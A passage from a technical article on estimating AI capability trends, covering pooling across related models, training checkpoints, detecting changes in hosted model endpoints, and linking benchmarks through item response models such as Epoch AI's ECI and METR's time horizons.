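$$\rho\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\,z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\right).$$

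Take $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.41$, the values from the worked example for PACE, and suppose that an evaluator has tested each of the two models once, with independent errors. Combining the prediction with the new model's own score gives these intervals:

| Correlation with predecessor | 95% interval for the new model |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.77 |
| 0.3 | ±0.76 |
| 0.7 | ±0.72 |
| 1 | ±0.66 |

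If the two models' deviations have a correlation of 1, the predecessor's result is as informative as a second test of the new model, but at a correlation of 0.3 it adds almost nothing. A longer test history helps only up to a point, because even if earlier tests had determined the predecessor's deviation exactly, a correlation of 0.7 would still leave an interval of ±0.61.

Published tables don't report $\rho$, but some evidence suggests that related models resemble one another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether 40 items could distinguish pairs of models on at least one safety benchmark. The test failed for 41 of 8,911 pairs, and in 24 of those 41, both models came from the same developer. Only about 7% of all possible pairs in the full set of 192 models share a developer, so same-developer pairs are heavily over-represented among those that are hard to separate.

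Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer's strengths therefore seem to carry over between its models but depend on the benchmark, so one developer may need a separate curve for each kind of task.

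Even models that start from the same weights resemble each other only partly. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared which problems improved when the same base model went through different runs of post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial training on text). Between runs from different families, the median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another, so one run's gains account for about 25% or 11% of the variation in the other's. These correlations are across problems rather than releases, so they can't be used as values of $\rho$.

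Pooling also requires that developers differ. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress. When companies are that close, one company's history adds little information beyond the industry average. Their capability curves also aren't independent, because researchers change employers and published methods spread, so a good idea can raise several curves within months.

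### New methods, small models and borrowed outputs

Earlier models are a weaker guide to a new one when the architecture or training method changes, which is also when the estimate matters most. OpenAI's o1 models were its first trained to reason at length before answering. An analyst who started from GPT-4o and added four months of progress at the frontier's usual rate would have predicted about 1.95 for o1-mini. Ho and colleagues estimate 2.16, which is higher by almost five months of progress. Shrinking o1-mini's estimate toward those of its predecessors would have hidden part of a real gain that later models kept.

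The break also left OpenAI with two lines of models. GPT-4.5, which did not use the new method, came out a month after o3-mini. It was 0.25 below the predicted level when judged against o3-mini, but only about 0.1 below when judged against GPT-4o, the last large model built in the older way. The size of the shortfall depends on which model the analyst treats as the predecessor, which a curve-fitting program cannot decide.

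Small models cause a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini came out two months after GPT-4o and scored 0.11 lower, because OpenAI had designed it to be cheap. An analyst who ignored its size would have predicted 1.86 instead of 1.66. A fixed deduction for small models doesn't solve the problem, since o4-mini was only 0.04 below o3, and o3-mini matched the larger o1. Letting the average curve depend on model size is better in principle, but many developers don't disclose it.

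Fitting a separate curve to each product line avoids mixing large and small models, but each record is very short. In Ho and colleagues' table, OpenAI's "mini" line has four points. Anthropic's Sonnet line has three, which rise from 1.81 to 1.97 to 2.22 within eight months. An analyst could estimate a product line's overall level from so few points, but would have to take most of its slope from other product lines.

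A model trained on another developer's outputs belongs partly to both developers' capability curves. For example, DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on outputs from its R1 model, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list both resulting models under DeepSeek. Seven models in their data have another developer's model in their names, including models that Nous Research and NVIDIA built on Llama. If Llama has an unusual weakness, it can show up in four developers' records, and an analyst who treats those records as independent will count the same evidence four times. The analyst could drop derived models or give all models with the same base a shared term, but neither works when a developer doesn't say whose outputs it used.

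### Task domains as parallel curves

METR's July 2025 comparison of time horizons across domains is the closest thing to a set of parallel capability curves. It covered nine domains, including software, mathematics contests, scientific knowledge, video understanding, computer use and self-driving. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains but different absolute horizons. Its summary does not give the number of models behind each curve. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every 207 days, that gap is a lag of three or four years.

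In PACE terms, the main pattern of variation would be a constant shift up or down on a logarithmic scale. An analyst could then estimate a new domain's shift from one or two measurements. But nine domains are too few to estimate the variance between them well.

The domains are not independent either, because the points on every curve come from the same models. As with repeated attempts at one task, this correlation limits how much additional curves can add. For example, if the deviations of any two domains had a correlation of 0.5, nine curves would give a less precise estimate of the average than two independent curves.

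Each parallel domain has its own tasks and human completion times, so a mistake in one domain's set does not affect the others. If a new release is above trend in software, mathematics and video understanding at once, a lucky choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation. But having separate human times also makes differences between domains hard to interpret, because an error in one domain's times looks like a real difference in capability level.

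Later work suggests the curves may be less parallel than the comparison implies. The safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to cyberattacks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours when limited to two million tokens, the units in which models read and write text. METR's software estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

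Human time may also be a poorer measure of difficulty outside software. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 76% of the tasks rated hard for people were hard for AI agents, but so were 44% of the tasks rated easy. The paper attributes this to the demands of seeing and operating a screen, and concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partly to computer use.

Benchmarks could provide more curves than domains, but the sets of models tested on them overlap unevenly. Ho and colleagues' data average 35 scores per benchmark, yet 20 of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's horizon data.

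Using only each benchmark's best score would discard much of this information. Ho and colleagues list 17 notable models from three developers, and only nine set a new high when they came out. The curve of best scores is flat between records, can never fall, and switches from one developer's model to another's. Like any series of maximum scores, it is biased upward. It describes the frontier on one test but is little help in measuring how a particular model or developer changes.

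### Training checkpoints

A training run allows true repeated measurements. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Testing the checkpoints in order shows how one network changed as it learned.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six openly available models. Two of the six were Pythia models and two were OLMo models, so the six curves come from fewer than six independent projects. The researchers first estimated the difficulty of each item from the results of 102 other models. They then gave each checkpoint the items that were most informative at its current ability, moving from easy items early in training to hard ones later. To measure how jagged a curve of $n$ scores is, they used

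$$\frac{n}{n-1}\times\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|x_{t+1}-x_t|}{|x_n-x_1|},$$

where $x_t$ is the score of checkpoint $t$. A curve that only rises has a value close to 1. With 50 items per benchmark, the value was 19.1 for an earlier way of selecting items and 6.5 for the adaptive method. Better items therefore removed much of the noise that a smoother would otherwise have to average away.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much benchmark scores vary between late checkpoints and between repeated training runs. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. The researchers also trained 20 models of this size, varying the random starting weights in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks with more variation between late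 checkpoints usually also had more variation between repeated runs. Across benchmarks, the variation between checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from starting weights and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. A single run can therefore give a fair idea of how much chance affects scores on a benchmark.

They also tested pooling directly. Developers often train small models on several datasets to choose the data for a large one. Averaging scores over the final checkpoints of both the small and large models, instead of using only the last checkpoint, raised the share of dataset pairs that the small models ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 tasks. At almost every stage of training, a moving average predicted the final ranking better than the latest checkpoint did. The gain is modest, but it is published evidence that averaging over time can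 improve decisions about AI models. Averaging does not correct for a poor choice of test items, because every checkpoint answers the same ones.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, applied the noise measure to the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion parameters. It dropped some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which models tended to alternate between favouring yes and favouring no.

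Machine-learning researchers have also developed a method much like PACE for such curves. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, learn the average curve and the covariance from past curves observed at irregular points. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first estimates each past curve $i$ at a fixed set of times, given the current average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which yields an estimate $m_i$ with uncertainty $C_i$. It then updates the shared quantities from all $S$ curves:

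$$\mu = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i\left[C_i + (m_i-\mu)(m_i-\mu)^{\top}\right].$$

Including $C_i$ keeps the algorithm from treating a smooth estimate of a sparsely observed curve as the true curve. The method consistently outperformed a neural-network method at predicting how learning curves would continue.

Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, used the method at Meta to judge proposed changes to recommendation models from scaled-down training runs. For the larger model, they learned the shared curve from nine past cases and tested it on seven new ones. Compared with using the scaled-down run's result directly, the method cut the error by 67% and 57% on two measures of click prediction and by 10% on a third. On a smaller model with 14 test cases, the reduction was 15%. Seven cases are too few to establish the size of the benefit,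 but the results show that a small set of past curves can be useful when the new curve is of the same kind.

Training curves track progress over training steps, not release dates. They can help a developer predict where a run will finish, but they contain no information about how much better next year's models will be. Outsiders also lack checkpoints for most frontier models, and public checkpoints come mainly from small open models.

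### Hosted services

Most users reach a model through an endpoint, an address where software sends requests and receives answers. The provider can change what runs there without changing the model's name. It may replace the weights, store them at lower precision to save money, or install different software. This concerns METR, which looks for a provider that runs an open-weight model stably and correctly before testing it.

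*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each request, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They compared adjacent windows of 24 samples, about a day each, and looked for differences that were unusually large for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers it makes changes regularly.

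Many endpoints do not reveal token probabilities, so other methods rely on answers alone. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts and tests whether the distribution of answers has shifted. In controlled trials, the system detected changes of model version, numerical precision and operating software. When several providers hosted the same model, stability differed considerably between them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two answers, so that a tiny change in the model can alter the result. The method was tested on 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers.

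Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used item response models for the same purpose in August 2026. In their first check, they give an endpoint 40 items with known difficulties, estimate its ability, and compare the result with an earlier estimate. "Ability" here means the tendency to give the responses that a safety benchmark rewards. The check raises an alarm if the estimate has shifted by more than the smallest difference that 40 items can resolve at that ability level.

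Two models with equal ability can still differ on individual items. The 41 pairs that the ability test could not separate disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the full set of benchmarks, and no pair of models disagreed on fewer than 284. The second check therefore compares answers item by item. The researchers retested 16 endpoints on 500 selected items each. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and declined to separate two catalogue entries that appeared to run the same weights.

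Such comparisons need a baseline, because an endpoint does not always repeat its own answers. An endpoint's repeated answers typically differed on 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, which used a more sensitive automatic grader. One endpoint's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items, against a baseline of 2.0% calculated for that case. The researchers concluded that the behaviour behind that model's name had changed.

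A change in behaviour does not prove that the provider changed the weights. When the researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible throughout a test, the ability check flagged 84% of the runs, even though the weights had not changed. An altered hidden instruction could have a similar effect.

A hosted service's curve will therefore probably have flat stretches separated by jumps. Within a flat stretch, averaging repeated tests reduces noise without assuming anything about progress. Because averaging across a jump mixes two systems, an analyst should look for jumps first and pool only tests from the same flat stretch. This requires knowing each test's provider and date as well as the model's release date.

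## Comparing models tested on different benchmarks

An analyst can average repeated tests of one hosted service because every test uses the same items. A series that covers several years of releases rarely uses the same items throughout, because evaluators replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, on which the same models score much lower. Smoothing the raw percentages would make this drop look like a loss of capability. Linking corrects for this by using shared items or shared test-takers to place results from different tests on one scale.

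### One model that connects two benchmarks

In this invented example, evaluators tested an early model on an old benchmark, a late model on a new one, and a third model, the bridge, on both.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | |
| Bridge | 90% | 20% |
| Late | | 50% |

The late model's score is 10 points lower than the early model's, but the two scores come from different tests. With a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve turns a score $s$ into the gap between capability and difficulty:

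$$C - D = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0.4 for a score of 60%, 2.2 for 90%, −1.4 for 20% and 0 for 50%. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0. The early model's capability is then 0.4 and the bridge model's is 2.2. The bridge model scored 20% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 1.4 below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3.6. The late model scored 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability is also 3.6.

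The late model is 3.2 units ahead of the early one. The curve predicts that the late model would score about 97% on the old benchmark and the early model about 4% on the new one.

Linking two benchmarks through one bridge model adds error. If each benchmark has 50 items, the bridge model's two scores have standard errors of 0.47 and 0.35 in log-odds, or 0.59 combined. This error shifts every model tested only on the new benchmark in the same direction, so testing more of these models would not reduce it. The smoothed trend would jump at the changeover, and an analyst could mistake the jump for a real break in the trend. Using four bridge models with independent errors would halve the error.

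### Without the bridge

Without the bridge, only two scores are left to determine two capabilities and two difficulties. Fixing the old benchmark's difficulty at 0 still gives the early model a capability of 0.4. The late model's capability equals the new benchmark's difficulty, but that difficulty could now take any value.

| Assumed difficulty of the new benchmark | Late model's lead over the early model |
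|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 5.6 |

Every row fits the scores perfectly. Adding models that were each tested on only one of the benchmarks would not help, because each adds one score and one unknown capability. An analyst could assume that capability rose steadily between the release dates and solve for the missing difficulty, but the resulting trend would just be the one the analyst assumed.

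Even with the bridge, the calculation assumed that both benchmarks have the same slope. If the new benchmark's slope is $a$, the late model's capability is $2.2 + 1.4/a$, which is 5.0 for a slope of 0.5 and 2.9 for a slope of 2. One shared model determines how far to shift one scale against the other, but not how much to stretch it, and the stretch changes the measured rate of progress.

A second model tested on both benchmarks can determine the stretch. Suppose the early model had scored 4% on the new benchmark, 1.8 below the bridge model in log-odds. The two models are also 1.8 apart on the old benchmark, so the slopes would be equal. But 4% of 50 items is only two passes, and one more lucky pass would lower the new benchmark's estimated slope to about three quarters of the old one's and raise the late model's estimated capability from 3.6 to 4.0.

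### The stitching model behind the ECI

In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in total.

Two ambiguities remain even when every benchmark is linked. Adding the same number to all capabilities and difficulties leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and multiplying them all by a constant while dividing the slopes by the same constant does too. Ho and colleagues removed both ambiguities by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

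The statistical model was fitted by least squares with a small penalty on large parameter values. This method returns an answer even when two groups of benchmarks have no AI model in common. In that case the penalty determines the estimated distance between the groups, and the output doesn't indicate that this has happened. Before trusting the fit, an analyst therefore has to check the table of scores to see whether shared AI models link all the benchmarks, directly or through other benchmarks.

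The links also vary in quality. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, with a consistent set-up and many of the same models. Other scores came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. If a bridge model has an unusually good scaffold on one benchmark, that benchmark looks too easy compared with the others.

Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while scores on individual benchmarks explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This supports the combined scale, although two measures that both rise over time would correlate to some extent anyway. On the fitted line, the frontier's annual gain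 of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon, or a doubling about every four months.

The 2025 error bars are hard to interpret because they show how far a model's capability must move before the fit becomes 5% worse, not a range with a stated probability of containing the true value.

### The current Bayesian index

Epoch AI now estimates the ECI with a Bayesian model that keeps the same curve and adds an explicit description of the noise. If the curve predicts an average score of $\mu$ on benchmark $b$, the observed score follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1:

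$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\mu\kappa_b,\ (1-\mu)\kappa_b\bigr), \qquad \kappa_b = \frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}.$$

The standard deviation of the score is then $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. It equals $\sigma_b$ when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_b$, so noisier benchmarks get less weight.

The priors, which describe what the analyst assumes before seeing the scores, are deliberately loose. On the scale used for fitting, they make every capability and difficulty between −50 and 50 equally likely. Slopes must be positive, and the program estimates from the data how much they differ between benchmarks, along with the typical noise level. The difficulties must sum to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, and these two constraints replace the special role of WinoGrande.

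The published ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. One ECI point is a twentieth of the estimated distance between the two. If chance made that estimate 10% too large, progress elsewhere on the scale would look about 9% slower than it was.

The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Ho and colleagues had required scores on at least four benchmarks, whatever the scores were. The newer rule excludes a model whose twenty scores are all near zero, because they would show only that the model is weak. If a model qualifies, the index uses all of its scores, including those outside the 10% to 90% range.

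In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. On a chart of raw scores, progress would look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI, although the capability gain is identical.

The statistical model behind the ECI uses no release dates, developer names or compute figures, so a steady rise in the index comes from the scores, not from an assumed trend. The index pools across benchmarks instead of across time. An old AI model's value can still change without a retest, because scores from newer models change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks they share.

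Two indices built with the same method are comparable only if enough models and benchmarks connect them. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, there are too few links between the internal and public data to compare Anthropic's values directly with the public ones.

### METR's changes of suite

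METR's time horizon is measured in human completion time, so it does not need shared models to define a scale. The estimates still depend on which tasks are in the suite, so changing the suite can distort the trend. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated the definitions or human completion times of 53 of the remaining tasks, leaving 102 unchanged.

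METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to their scaffold, and some were far from the frontier when released. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the old horizons and joined them to the new ones. This hybrid series had the same long-run doubling time as the old series, 196 days. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

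METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The seven models for which its comparison lists both horizons allow a rough calculation of the effect. A classical way to link two tests matches the mean and the spread of the shared test-takers:

$$y_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{new}} + \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}\,(y_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $y$ is a log horizon, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the seven log horizons on each suite. This conversion is an illustration, not METR's own method. The standard deviation on the new suite is 1.27 times that on the old one, so the conversion lengthens horizons above about an hour and shortens those below it. Dividing the old suite's doubling time since 2023, 165 days, by 1.27 gives 130 days. METR measured 131 days on the new suite, so the change of tasks can account for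 almost all of the apparent speed-up.

However, this link depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4, the only weak models among the seven. Without them, the ratio is 1.06. The three oldest horizons in the hybrid series are an even bigger problem. If the stretch of 1.27 also applied to them, a one-minute horizon would become 20 seconds, and long-run progress would look faster. None of the seven models has a horizon that short, so their results can't be used to check this conversion.

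The new suite's doubling time since 2023 lies within the old suite's confidence interval, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. That interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks, and the two suites should agree more closely because they share 102 tasks.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added an index called MCI alongside the time horizon. Newsroom America reports that the update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The reported doubling time is now 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is 21 days shorter than January's estimate for the period since 2023, but changing the task suite in January had shortened the estimate by 34 days, so the new difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

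### Benchmarks whose difficulty drifts

Linking assumes that a shared benchmark is equally difficult for every model. The assumption fails if the questions leak into training data, because the benchmark then becomes easier for later models. Suppose a leak raised the bridge model's score on the old benchmark from 80% to 90%. That would raise its estimated capability from 1.4 to 2.2. The estimates of the new benchmark's difficulty and the late model's capability would both rise from 2.8 to 3.6, even though nobody tested the late model on the leaked questions.

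Analysts can look for leaks by comparing results on public and private items, as METR did with its suite. Many benchmarks have no private items, so analysts use a test from educational measurement. They check whether newer models do better on a particular benchmark than older models with the same estimated capability. If so, the benchmark has differential functioning, meaning its difficulty depends on which models are being tested.

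Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied this test while building a price index for AI services. The index needs a measure of quality, so Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten anchor benchmarks connect older and newer models. Each has at least ten scores for models from before July 2024 and at least ten for later models, and still distinguishes among the later ones. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any flaw in an anchor affects the whole scale.

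Zhu could test nine of the anchors by models' release year, and six showed differential functioning. Leaks are a plausible cause, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Differences in who did the testing might also contribute, since developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed enough to affect the price index, which estimates how much more buyers pay for each unit of capability. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from about 59% to 32%. Zhu's pre-specified method, which allows for error in the capability estimates, gave a smaller change that could be due to chance.

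A capability trend also depends on the distances between models, so two scales that rank models identically can still give different rates of progress. In Zhu's data, the average capability of models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations over 18 months with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six suspect ones, so that trend was robust to dropping them. Other summaries that use the same scale may not be, as the price result shows.

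Correcting wrong answers in a benchmark's key creates a similar problem, because scores from before and after the correction belong to different tests. The safest approach is to treat the revised benchmark as a new item with its own difficulty, and to link the two versions through models tested on both. Keeping one difficulty for both versions would make the correction look like a change in the models.

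*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) had to compare models tested on different benchmarks to measure how quickly a model loses revenue to newer rivals. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a composite index, but rescales it whenever it revises the underlying benchmarks. The paper instead fitted an item response model to the separate benchmark scores, giving each model a single capability score. It set GPT-4o's score to zero and used one standard deviation across priced models as the unit.

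That scale covers 88% of the model versions in their data. They identified frontier versions using a chain-linked form of the published index, which covers every version. Chain-linking joins successive editions of an index where they overlap, so it needs no benchmark-level scores, but an error at one join carries over to everything after it. Unlike Zhu's price result, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how strongly buyers respond to capability stayed stable when they measured capability with different sets of benchmarks.

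### Saturation and the number of scores

Under the ECI's noise model, one score on benchmark $b$, whose slope is $\alpha_b$, determines a model's capability with a standard error of about

$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, this is 4 ECI points at an expected score of 50%, 9 points at 95% and 20 points at 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows a steeper loss of precision in a toy model of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, where a score of 50% determines the ECI to within 0.75 points and a score of 95% only to within 4. The loss is steeper because the toy model has the same noise at every score, while Epoch AI's noise shrinks near the maximum.

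The beta distribution cannot produce a value of exactly 1, so Epoch AI enters perfect scores as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) found that this choice affects the index. With noise of 0.1, entering a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% makes an expected score of 95% about 16 times more plausible relative to one of 90%, even though the model's results are the same.

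Most models at first score near zero on a new benchmark, on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which may also lead to overestimating the capability of the first model to do well on one. A curve that runs from 0% to 100% can also have the wrong limits, because random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

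Zhu found that estimates were more certain for newer and more capable models. The median standard error was 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 in the most capable fifth. By release year, it fell from 0.197 for 2024 models to 0.097 for 2026 models. Zhu had expected the reverse because of saturation, and on METR's suite the newest models did have the least certain estimates. Most of the pattern Zhu found is explained by the number of scores, since developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. Epoch AI likewise acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritises frontier models and has patchier coverage of smaller ones.

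An index that keeps adding harder benchmarks can measure a strong model precisely, because the additional scores can outweigh the effect of saturation. With the same slope and noise as before, an older model with four scores near 50% has a standard error of 2 points. A frontier model with eight scores near 50% and eight near 95% has a standard error of 1.3 points, even though half of its benchmarks are nearly saturated. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide because it came from a single suite near its ceiling, with no other benchmarks to narrow the estimate.

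Part of Zhu's result comes from the choice of statistical model, which assumes the same amount of noise in the log-odds of every score. A score of 99% then carries as much information about capability as a score of 50% on the same benchmark, so saturation does not directly increase standard errors. Having more scores does help, but the improvement toward the frontier would probably be smaller under Epoch AI's noise model. A small standard error also does not rule out a defect in the anchors, which can shift the estimates for many frontier models together.

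### More than one kind of capability

A single scale works best if models that are better at one kind of task are also better at others. Otherwise, a link between benchmarks depends on which tasks the models that provide it are good at. Suppose the new benchmark in the small example tests coding, and the bridge model is one unit better at coding than at the tasks in the old benchmark. The new benchmark's true difficulty would be 4.6, but the link would put it at 3.6, so the late model would appear one unit weaker than it is. Ho and colleagues' prediction errors for Claude and Gemini models are weak evidence of such specialisation.

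A multidimensional item response model gives each model several capabilities. With two, the chance of passing item $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{i1}C_1 + a_{i2}C_2 - d_i)}},$$

where $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ measure how much the item depends on each capability and $d_i$ sets its overall difficulty. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* fits such a model to results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Its developers, at a non-profit research institute, did not tell the program what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which they interpreted as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

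Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias usually counted as a safety benchmark, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones, which it should answer. Results on the harmful requests followed the safety dimension, while results on the harmless ones followed general reasoning. The average score on such a benchmark can rise because of either capability, so using it to link models tested on different benchmarks could count progress in reasoning as progress in safety.

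More dimensions make linking harder. With one dimension, two shared models are enough in principle to determine the shift and the stretch. With $K$ dimensions, the analyst must also determine how the axes of the two tests line up. This takes at least $K+1$ suitably varied shared models, each with enough results on both tests to estimate all $K$ capabilities, and noise raises the number needed in practice. Zhu could not test for several dimensions because too few models had taken the same combinations of benchmarks. When Zhu fitted a separate item response model to each of five benchmarks with question-level data, the resulting rankings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the overall scale, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

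Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a simpler alternative. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability in software engineering or mathematics from the relevant benchmarks only. The new estimates stay on the general index's scale and show how much a model's score depends on the choice of benchmarks. But the difficulties still come from a statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability, so any error in how the general index links benchmarks carries over into each domain.

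*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends Barry's Bayesian model to four capabilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. It also places groups of people on these axes. If the trend in fluid intelligence stays linear, AI models will pass the strongest human groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs converged on a second solution that places the human groups slightly differently, which shifts the predicted dates by a few months to years.

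METR's November tasks suggest another division, between work that a program can check and work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an evaluator adds many such tasks to a suite made up mostly of coding, a single index will rise more slowly even if coding ability keeps improving at the same rate. Separate curves for the two kinds of work would show this, but each would be based on fewer scores.

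## Whether a model's release date should inform its estimate

The fewer scores an evaluator has for a model, the more the results of models released around the same time can improve its estimate. METR and Epoch AI still estimate each model without using its release date, and fit trends afterwards. Building the trend into the estimates should make them more accurate on average, but the analyst's assumptions about progress would then affect every model's estimate.

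### Two-stage and joint estimation

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if model $j$ passes task $i$ and 0 if it fails. Write $\theta_j$ for the model's capability, $b_i$ for the task's difficulty and $x_j$ for the release date. A two-stage analysis first finds, for each model separately, the capability that makes its own results most probable:

$$\hat\theta_j = \arg\max_{\theta}\sum_i \log P(Y_{ij}\mid\theta,b_i).$$

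It then fits a trend to the finished estimates:

$$\hat\theta_j = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_j + \text{error}.$$

METR's doubling times come from this design, with human completion time in place of $b_i$. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise started from finished ECI values.

A joint analysis estimates capabilities, difficulties and trend together:

$$p(\theta,b,\gamma,\sigma_v\mid Y)\ \propto\ \prod_{i,j}P(Y_{ij}\mid\theta_j,b_i)\ \prod_j N\bigl(\theta_j\mid f_\gamma(x_j),\,\sigma_v^2\bigr)\times\text{priors}.$$

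The first product measures how well the capabilities explain the test results, as in the two-stage design. The second, which that design lacks, is a normal density centred on the trend $f_\gamma$, so a capability is less plausible the further it lies from the trend at that model's date. The trend therefore affects estimates most for models whose results are few or ambiguous. This effect weakens as the scatter $\sigma_v$ grows, and disappears when $\sigma_v$ is very large.

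When each $\hat\theta_j$ has a roughly normal error with standard deviation $s_j$, the pull is ordinary shrinkage. The estimate keeps a fraction $w_j = \sigma_v^2/(\sigma_v^2+s_j^2)$ of the gap between the model's own result and the trend. Averaging over the unknown capabilities also shows what the joint analysis uses to estimate the trend itself:

$$\hat\theta_j \sim N\bigl(f_\gamma(x_j),\ \sigma_v^2+s_j^2\bigr).$$

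This is a weighted regression on the date-free estimates. In this simple case, a joint analysis and a carefully weighted two-stage analysis give the same trend and differ only in their results for individual models.

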